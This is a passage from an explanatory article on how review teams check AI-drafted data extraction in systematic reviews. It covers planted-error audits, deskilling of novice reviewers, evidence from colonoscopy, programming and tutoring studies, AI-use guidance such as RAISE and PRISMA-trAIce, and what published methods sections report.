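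The scores should describe the team, not its members. If five people share 60 planted errors, each sees 12, and the interval for someone who catches 9 of them runs from 47% to 91%. At airports, over the four years, screeners needed an average of 125 false threats each before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them, and 214 before 80% did. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% when a score has consequences for someone's job. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling data before judging anyone. A review team will almost never have 200 planted errors for each checker, so it can't rank its checkers fairly.

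## What happens to the skills of new reviewers

An audit with planted errors measures how well a team's current checkers work. Most of them probably learned before software could extract data, by reading trial reports and filling in blank forms. Someone who joins a team now may check AI drafts from the first day. Deskilling can therefore mean that experienced reviewers lose the ability to extract data unaided, or that new reviewers never develop it.

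An experienced reviewer who has become rusty probably needs only practice, and the team can compare their recent work with their earlier work. Someone who never learned to extract data has to be taught, and the team has no earlier work to use for comparison. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption mostly show how people use existing skills, not how they form new ones. The same is true of most studies of AI-assisted extraction. A team can't use good results from reviewers who learned on blank forms to predict how well people trained on AI drafts will check them.

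### What extracting data teaches

A novice who looks for the number of dropouts in ten trials learns that it is often in the flow diagram, under "lost to follow-up". They also learn that "response" can mean a 50% fall in symptoms in one trial and a 30% fall in another. After a while, they start to notice numbers that look wrong. If most trials report standard deviations of about 9 on a depression scale, a reported value of 0.9 in a group of 100 people is probably a standard error.

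The psychologist Brooke Macnamara makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 commentary on AI data extraction. She writes that a person who finds a quirk in one paper, such as degrees of freedom that don't match the sample size, learns to check for it in others. She doubts a proposal to bring in a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI, because the second person would see too little of the literature. A team might well give that second role to its newest member.

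Someone who checks a draft gets less of this practice, because the software has already chosen the passage and decided which number fits the field. Macnamara also warns of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which people believe they have considered everything when they have considered only what the AI showed them. Besides the main article, a careful reviewer reads a trial's supplements, its preregistration and any other reports of it, such as a dissertation. If the software has read only the article's PDF, an experienced checker may suspect something is missing, but a novice who has only checked drafts might not know these other documents exist.

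Macnamara adds that relying on AI may weaken people's skills even when they work without it. This would leave them less able to detect the AI's errors, which could make them more complacent still. This is plausible, but her commentary analyses no data and calls for experiments.

Novices might also learn from AI drafts. A good draft with source links could serve as a worked example, a problem shown with its solution, and show a novice where to find the number randomised without an hour's searching. Newer reviewers in the Norwegian test of RobotReviewer liked its highlights for this reason. But a worked example should be correct, and learners need to find out when they have misunderstood it. If a draft gives 212, the number analysed, as the number randomised, a novice who accepts it may learn to confuse the two, and nobody may ever correct them.

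Extracting data by oneself doesn't guarantee feedback either, since a person who misreads a table may never find out. Independent dual extraction provides some feedback because the two people have to discuss their differences. If a team replaces it with an AI draft and a novice checker, the novice loses both the practice of extracting data and the discussion.

Some maths experiments suggest that AI can help people learn when it explains things. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. The Decoder reports positive results for GPT-4 tutoring from another experiment, in which nearly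 1,200 people either tried problems first or saw the answers first, then took an unaided test. A pre-filled form usually gives only the answer, so these results support adding explanations to drafts more than they support using ordinary drafts as training.

### What is known about novice reviewers

No published study seems to have randomly assigned trainees to learn extraction or screening with or without AI and then tested them unaided. *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support* (2026) describes a graduate software engineering course that came close to comparing the two approaches. Groups of students were supposed to carry out reviews both by hand and with AI. Sometimes they asked the AI to criticise decisions they had already made, and sometimes they had it produce whole parts of the review, such as the research questions and search strings. Some groups began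 extracting data, but without a consistent standard, and only one produced a fairly complete outline of a review. The course shows how easily students can go from practising with AI help to having the AI do the work, though it doesn't show which method taught them more.

Researchers have also rarely studied training without AI. *Training and Experience in Study Selection (TESS)*, the protocol for a small randomised trial, found no earlier studies of whether training improves novices' screening. It does describe a study of quality appraisal in which 14 doctoral students received two hours of training and compared their practice scores with an expert's. Afterwards, 43% of them judged 7 of 9 criteria correctly.

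The Data Abstraction Assistant trial offers better evidence on experience. The more experienced participants, who had at least three published reviews, made only slightly fewer errors overall than the others, but E and colleagues also compared the two groups by type of data. An odds ratio below 1 means the experienced group was less likely to make an error.

| Type of data | Odds ratio for an error, more against less experienced | 95% confidence interval |
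|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and results | 0.53 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
| Study design | 0.83 | 0.64 to 1.09 |
| Baseline characteristics | 1.42 | 0.97 to 2.06 |

Only the first interval excludes 1, so the other two differences could be due to chance. But the first difference is large. If the less experienced people got half of the outcome items wrong, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean the experienced people got about 35% wrong. Outcomes are also the data that go into the meta-analysis. Since most of the errors in outcome data were omissions, the experienced people probably did better mainly because they knew what to look for.

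Experience also gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions on mammograms. But experience wasn't randomly assigned in either case, and people who go on to publish three reviews may have been more careful from the start. E and colleagues reasonably conclude that novices need better training on complex items, but their analysis can't show what kind of practice would provide it.

### Experienced doctors after they start using AI

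The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

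In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced at their centres and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This was a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

The patients may also have differed between the two periods in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was switched on. This was also below the earlier 28.4%, though the gap could be due to chance. Trials generally find that such software helps, so either the loss of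 skill outweighed the help or something besides the AI had lowered detection.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, so unrelated drift can't explain the drop. But the same argument makes a real loss of skill less likely. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change of habit, which is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

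In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advises against blaming AI alone. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results reassuring. The evidence on experts is therefore mixed, and none of the doctors in the Polish study was a beginner.

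### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were acquiring a skill. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant while using Trio, an add-on for the programming language Python that none of them had used before. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. (The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.)

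The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and diagnose errors in code. These questions are the most like checking a form. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median was three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

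| How people used the AI | Participants | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

This table leaves out two other patterns, and the groups are very small. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been keener to learn. Still, the last row gives some reason to hope that people can learn from a finished draft.

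The experiment lasted about an hour, and the researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible. A new reviewer who expects to work on a review for a year has more reason to learn. *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a blog post by Goedecke, questions some readers' claim that the study proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The study doesn't show that AI made people slower, since the AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be chance.

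A wrong entry in a form also produces no error message, so unless a colleague points out their mistakes, people may learn less from extracting data without AI than from programming without it.

### Pupils practising maths with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly a thousand high school pupils. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions at a school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam on similar problems without help.

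The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
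| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The paper reports that GPT Base lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 5 percentage points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same. Practice scores therefore didn't show how much pupils had learned, and a team that judged trainees by the accuracy of their AI-assisted forms could be misled in the same way. Asking trainees how much they had learned wouldn't help much, because the pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

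The exam came straight after the practice, so the study can't show how much the pupils remembered months later. GPT Base, which used GPT-4, was also right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem. A newer model would mislead pupils less often, but Bastani and colleagues think the main harm came from pupils relying on the chatbot for answers, and a more accurate chatbot would make that more tempting.

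The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" A pre-filled form supplies the answer before the trainee asks, so it is closer to GPT Base than to GPT Tutor. Software used for training could mark the page that contains the sample size and leave the trainee to enter the number. Based on this evidence, that should avoid most of the harm, though trainees might not learn more than they would with a blank form.

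### A trial with trainee reviewers

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a repeated finding that AI raises people's immediate performance, while their later unaided ability stays the same or falls, depending on how they use it. According to the paper, current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Researchers would have to test trainee reviewers to find out how AI affects their skills.

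Medical training offers a partial model. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports experiments on cancer diagnosis that separately varied whether novices had AI during training and during the later task. In the second experiment, one group of the 240 medical trainees had AI for the first 15 of 30 cases and none for the rest.

In a trial for reviewers, half of the trainees would practise on blank forms and half on AI drafts. A random half of each group would also receive a corrected form after every paper, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the drafts from the effect of feedback. Everyone should practise for the same number of hours. The trainees with drafts would then get through more papers, and the comparison should include this because it is an advantage of drafts.

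All the trainees would take a test on unfamiliar papers immediately afterwards and another three months later. They would extract data from some papers onto blank forms and, for others, check drafts containing planted errors, including missing outcomes. The researchers would count the planted errors that trainees caught and the correct entries that they changed by mistake.

Both tests are needed because unaided extraction may not matter much to a team that always has AI. If people trained on drafts did worse on blank forms but caught just as many planted errors, the team's daily work would suffer little, though it would still need someone who could extract data unaided to prepare the answer key for an audit. If they caught fewer planted errors, training on drafts would be making them worse at checking the AI's work.

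To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two kinds of practice, the trial would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

trainees for each, or 126 in all. A difference as large as Shen and Tamkin's, 0.74 standard deviations, would need only about 29 for each. Finding out whether feedback cancels the harm from drafts would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall difference of the same size. The basic trial is feasible, since Tang and colleagues recruited 100 postgraduates for their study of extraction errors.

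Macnamara proposes a different experiment, in which skilled researchers would use AI as an assistant, a judge or an independent second coder, or work without it. She expects people to defer less to an assistant than to a judge. Because the participants would already know how to extract data, the experiment couldn't show what novices fail to learn.

Until someone runs a trial with novices, a team could have each new member extract their first ten trials on blank forms and then go through the differences with an experienced colleague. At the speeds measured in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, the extraction would take about 84 minutes longer than checking ten drafts. A novice would need more time than that, and the discussion would add to it.

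## What guidance asks of the human check and what reviews report

Readers of a finished review have to rely on its methods section to learn how the authors checked the software's drafts, and authors tend to report there what journals and guidance call for. Current guidance includes instructions to oversee the AI and report how it was used, but much less on how to check a draft.

### The joint position statement

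Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which cover health care, social policy and the environment, agreed on a common AI policy in 2025. Their *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) says that review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. They remain responsible for the result and should use AI with human oversight. They should also declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", for instance about a study's eligibility, risk of bias or data.

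The statement gives little guidance on the check itself. "Wherever possible and practical", authors should describe "any steps taken to verify AI‐generated outputs". A team could satisfy this request by writing that one author checked all the data. Flemyng and colleagues discuss several kinds of bias in the software, such as the effect of training it only on papers in English, but not people's tendency to accept its suggestions.

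They also say that the foundation of human oversight is weighing up whether to use a tool. This is sensible, but a team could choose its software carefully and still approve every entry without reading it.

### Validating the software or verifying its output

The policy builds on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations first posted in September 2024 and since expanded into three papers. Two researchers from University College London presented it in April 2026 at *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*, a session for the US National Academies. The Academies are updating their standards for systematic reviews.

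In their slides *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguish validation from verification. Validation means testing whether a tool performs well enough in the particular review, and they expect it whenever AI helps with screening, extraction or quality assessment. Verification means having people check that the output is correct, for example when AI drafts text or translates search queries.

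Nested Knowledge, a software vendor, interprets the April 2026 version of RAISE in its guide *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. On its reading, a team may use AI screening decisions or extracted data without full verification only if validation within the review finds them adequate, for example comparable to people's work. The vendor stresses that this is its own interpretation, and it has a commercial interest in one that permits less checking. According to the guide, the RAISE recommendations also include human review of LLM extractions for invented and missing data.

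Validation measures the draft's error rate, but it can underestimate that rate if the people checking the draft see it before extracting their own answers. Suppose a team tests its software on 1,000 entries and 100 are wrong, so the true accuracy is 90%. A checker who catches 60 of the errors will report 94% accuracy, and a less careful checker who catches 30 will report 97%. Poor checking therefore makes the software look more accurate, which makes it easier to justify checking less. The team can avoid this by comparing the software's entries with answers that people extracted without seeing the draft.

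Even a sound validation of a tool doesn't show how much a human check adds. Thomas and Hair advise teams to decide what performance is acceptable by considering the harm a tool's errors could do and the degree of human oversight. That decision depends on the share of errors that checkers catch as well as on the software's accuracy. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on what performance is good enough. Cochrane is testing two tools with its own review teams, and Nested Knowledge, which makes one of them, expected interim results in mid-2026.

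The slides and the older 2025 position statement both contain a template for describing AI use in a protocol. The slides' template is an improvement because only it asks for the degree of human oversight, including steps to "review, verify, or override" the output.

### A detailed checklist without official standing

The most specific questions about the human check come from PRISMA-trAIce, a reporting checklist that Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, adapted from existing guidelines on AI in medical research. One item covers how many people checked the AI's output, whether they worked independently, what training they had, how they saw the output, what proportion of it they checked, and how they settled disagreements.

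The item "How were AI outputs presented to reviewers?" comes closest to addressing automation bias, though no item uses the term. A full answer would tell a reader a lot, but the item doesn't require reviewers to report whether they read the paper before or after the AI draft, or how many entries they changed.

Other items are for reporting the AI's accuracy and its agreement with human reviewers, if the team measured them. But if those reviewers had already seen the AI's answers, as in the Norwegian test of RobotReviewer, the agreement figure measures how often they accepted those answers.

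Under the checklist, authors should also separate the records that AI excluded from those that people excluded. This works when AI and people act separately, but not when a person clicks to confirm an AI recommendation to exclude a record. Listing that record as a human exclusion would hide the AI's part in the decision.

The executive group of PRISMA, the standard reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, doesn't recognise this checklist. Moher, Page and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA-trAIce*, write that the checklist's developers did not follow the group's process for new extensions and gave very little information about how they chose the items. Holst and colleagues had themselves called it a proposal that still needed formal consensus. The executive group is working on official guidance for AI tools. Until that appears, authors can use the questions, but they shouldn't present the answers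 as compliance with an official PRISMA extension.

| Document | Names automation bias? | How should people check? | Asks for a catch rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position (Flemyng and colleagues) | No | With "human oversight"; authors choose the method | No |
| RAISE slides (Thomas and Hair) | No | Validate the software within the review for screening, extraction and appraisal; verify some other outputs | No |
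| PRISMA-trAIce items (Holst and colleagues) | No | Authors describe their method in detail, but no method is prescribed | No, only for the AI's own performance |

It is reasonable not to require every team to report a catch rate, since a single review rarely has room for enough planted errors to measure one well. But a team can state in one sentence whether the checker saw the AI's answer first, and none of the three documents clearly calls for this.

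### What published disclosures contain

Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure*, examined 188 systematic reviews that had a separate statement about AI use. They searched Google Scholar in May 2025 for phrases such as "Declaration of Generative AI" and drew a random sample of the results.

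In 173 of the reviews (92%), the authors reported using the tools only for writing, such as proofreading. That leaves at most 15 reviews that disclosed any other use, so the sample can show very little about how people check AI-assisted screening or extraction.

Bastounis and colleagues wanted to know how authors had validated the AI's output and how far people had been involved. Their article counts neither, but they published the individual statements in a dataset. They describe the statements about validation as nearly uniform and conclude that authors shared too little about their procedures. Only two of the 188 reviews gave even a generic description of what the language model did, and another two reported their prompts.

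The uniformity probably comes partly from the journals. Elsevier published or supported the journals that supplied 70% of the sample, and Bastounis and colleagues suggest that some disclosures may serve more to protect the publisher than to inform readers. They also searched for the headings that journals supply, which favoured standard wording and would have missed teams that described AI-assisted extraction only in their methods sections. The 92% is therefore a poor guide to how often review teams use AI for screening or extraction, especially now.

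Reviews often leave out how people checked each other's work, too. In the same sample, 53% of the reviews didn't state whether two people had extracted the data independently, and 61% didn't state whether two people had screened the full texts independently. Reviews that are vague about these checks will probably also be vague about how people checked an AI's output.

### Three workflows and what a reader can infer

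Some recent reviews describe AI-assisted work in much more detail. Nielsen, Bricca and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, used Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-5, to extract data from 76 publications on children with chronic illnesses. The researcher who had supervised Copilot checked its output, and then a colleague checked it again. They recorded their changes and reported "minor amendments" for 43 of the 76 publications (57%).

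This shows that people made changes, which most disclosures don't show. But 57% is the share of publications with at least one change, not the share of entries changed. If the form had 20 fields, the 76 publications would contain 1,520 entries, and one change in each of 43 publications would affect under 3% of them. The true share could be much higher, since one publication may have needed many changes.

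Nielsen and colleagues explain that in most amendments, the checkers made descriptions consistent or calculated figures that the papers didn't state, such as the participants' age. Copilot may have copied almost everything else correctly, or the checkers may have noticed untidy entries more readily than plausible wrong ones, as doctors did when they edited a reply and left its medical error in place. The published description fits both explanations, and the other 33 publications are just as ambiguous.

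Separate totals for the two checks would have helped in estimating the share of errors each person caught. If the first person had corrected 40 errors and the second had found only 10 more, each would probably have caught about three quarters of the errors present when they checked, not counting any that neither could detect.

In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* (Alagna, Prox and Hanisch, 2026), two people independently extracted data from the included studies before consulting the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alagna and colleagues chose this order to reduce the risk from invented data.

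A reader can infer that the values Claude extracted did not anchor the original extraction. This is strong protection, and it was feasible because the review had only nine studies. But in the methods section, Alagna and colleagues don't report how many entries the reviewers changed after seeing Claude's output, or whether they returned to the paper before each change. Claude may have found several errors or none, and its output may have led the reviewers to replace a correct value. Alagna and colleagues could have settled this by reporting how many entries they changed and how many of those changes the papers supported.

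In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of software testing by Mughal and Bilal (2026), two people checked the AI's screening without seeing its decisions or each other's. Claude Opus 4.8 had screened 2,245 records and kept 178. The two people screened a verification set of 385 records, made up of all 178 that the model had kept and a random 207 of the 2,067 it had excluded.

| | People kept | People excluded | Total |
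|---|---|---|---|
| **Model kept** | 114 | 64 | 178 |
| **Model excluded (sample)** | 1 | 206 | 207 |

The two people agreed on whether to keep a record 90.4% of the time. Mixing the model's exclusions with its inclusions meant they eventually kept 30% of what they read, so relevant records were not rare enough to make them less attentive.

Mughal and Bilal report that the model found 114 of 115 relevant records (99.1%). That figure applies only to the verification set, which included every record the model had kept but only a tenth of those it had excluded. One missed record in that tenth suggests about ten among all the exclusions, so the model would have found 114 of about 124 relevant records, or 92%.

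Mughal and Bilal estimate that about nine relevant records remain among the 1,860 exclusions that nobody reread, with a wide interval from 0 to about 50. At the upper end, the model would have found only about 69% of the relevant records. Their rule for settling disagreements could also hide some misses, because they excluded a record if one person rejected it and the other answered "maybe".

Still, this is the only one of the three reports that lets a reader estimate how many errors remain. It gives no catch rate because the people weren't checking the AI's suggestions. They made their own decisions, which then served as the standard for judging the model. They did this only for the 385 records in the verification set, so the other 1,860 depend on the model alone.

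### What a methods section would need

Five pieces of information would let a reader judge a human check:

1. What the checker saw, such as a bare value, a link to its source or a written reason.
2. Whether the checker read the paper, or made a decision, before seeing the AI's answer.
3. Which entries the checker compared with the source, and whether that included a search for missing ones.
4. How many entries the checker changed, with corrected values, added data and changes of wording counted separately.
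5. The catch rate, if the team measured it, with the number and types of errors in the test.

Teams can already do much of this when people do the work without AI. Bastounis and colleagues had one person extract their data and four others verify it. They reported that 45 of the 188 reviews needed discussion, named the variables that caused the most disagreement, and published both sets of forms.

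An invented example for an AI draft might read: "Two people split the checking of 2,400 LLM-filled entries. They saw each value with a link to its source before they read the paper. They compared all outcome data with the paper, searched its methods section for missing outcomes, and checked a random fifth of the other entries. They corrected 90 values, reworded 60 entries and added 40 missing outcomes. In a separate test, they caught 45 of 60 planted errors."

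A reader would learn from this that the draft could have anchored the checkers, that nobody checked most of the study characteristics, and that the checkers may have missed roughly a quarter of errors like the planted ones. A team that hadn't run the test could replace the last sentence with "We did not measure how many errors the check caught."
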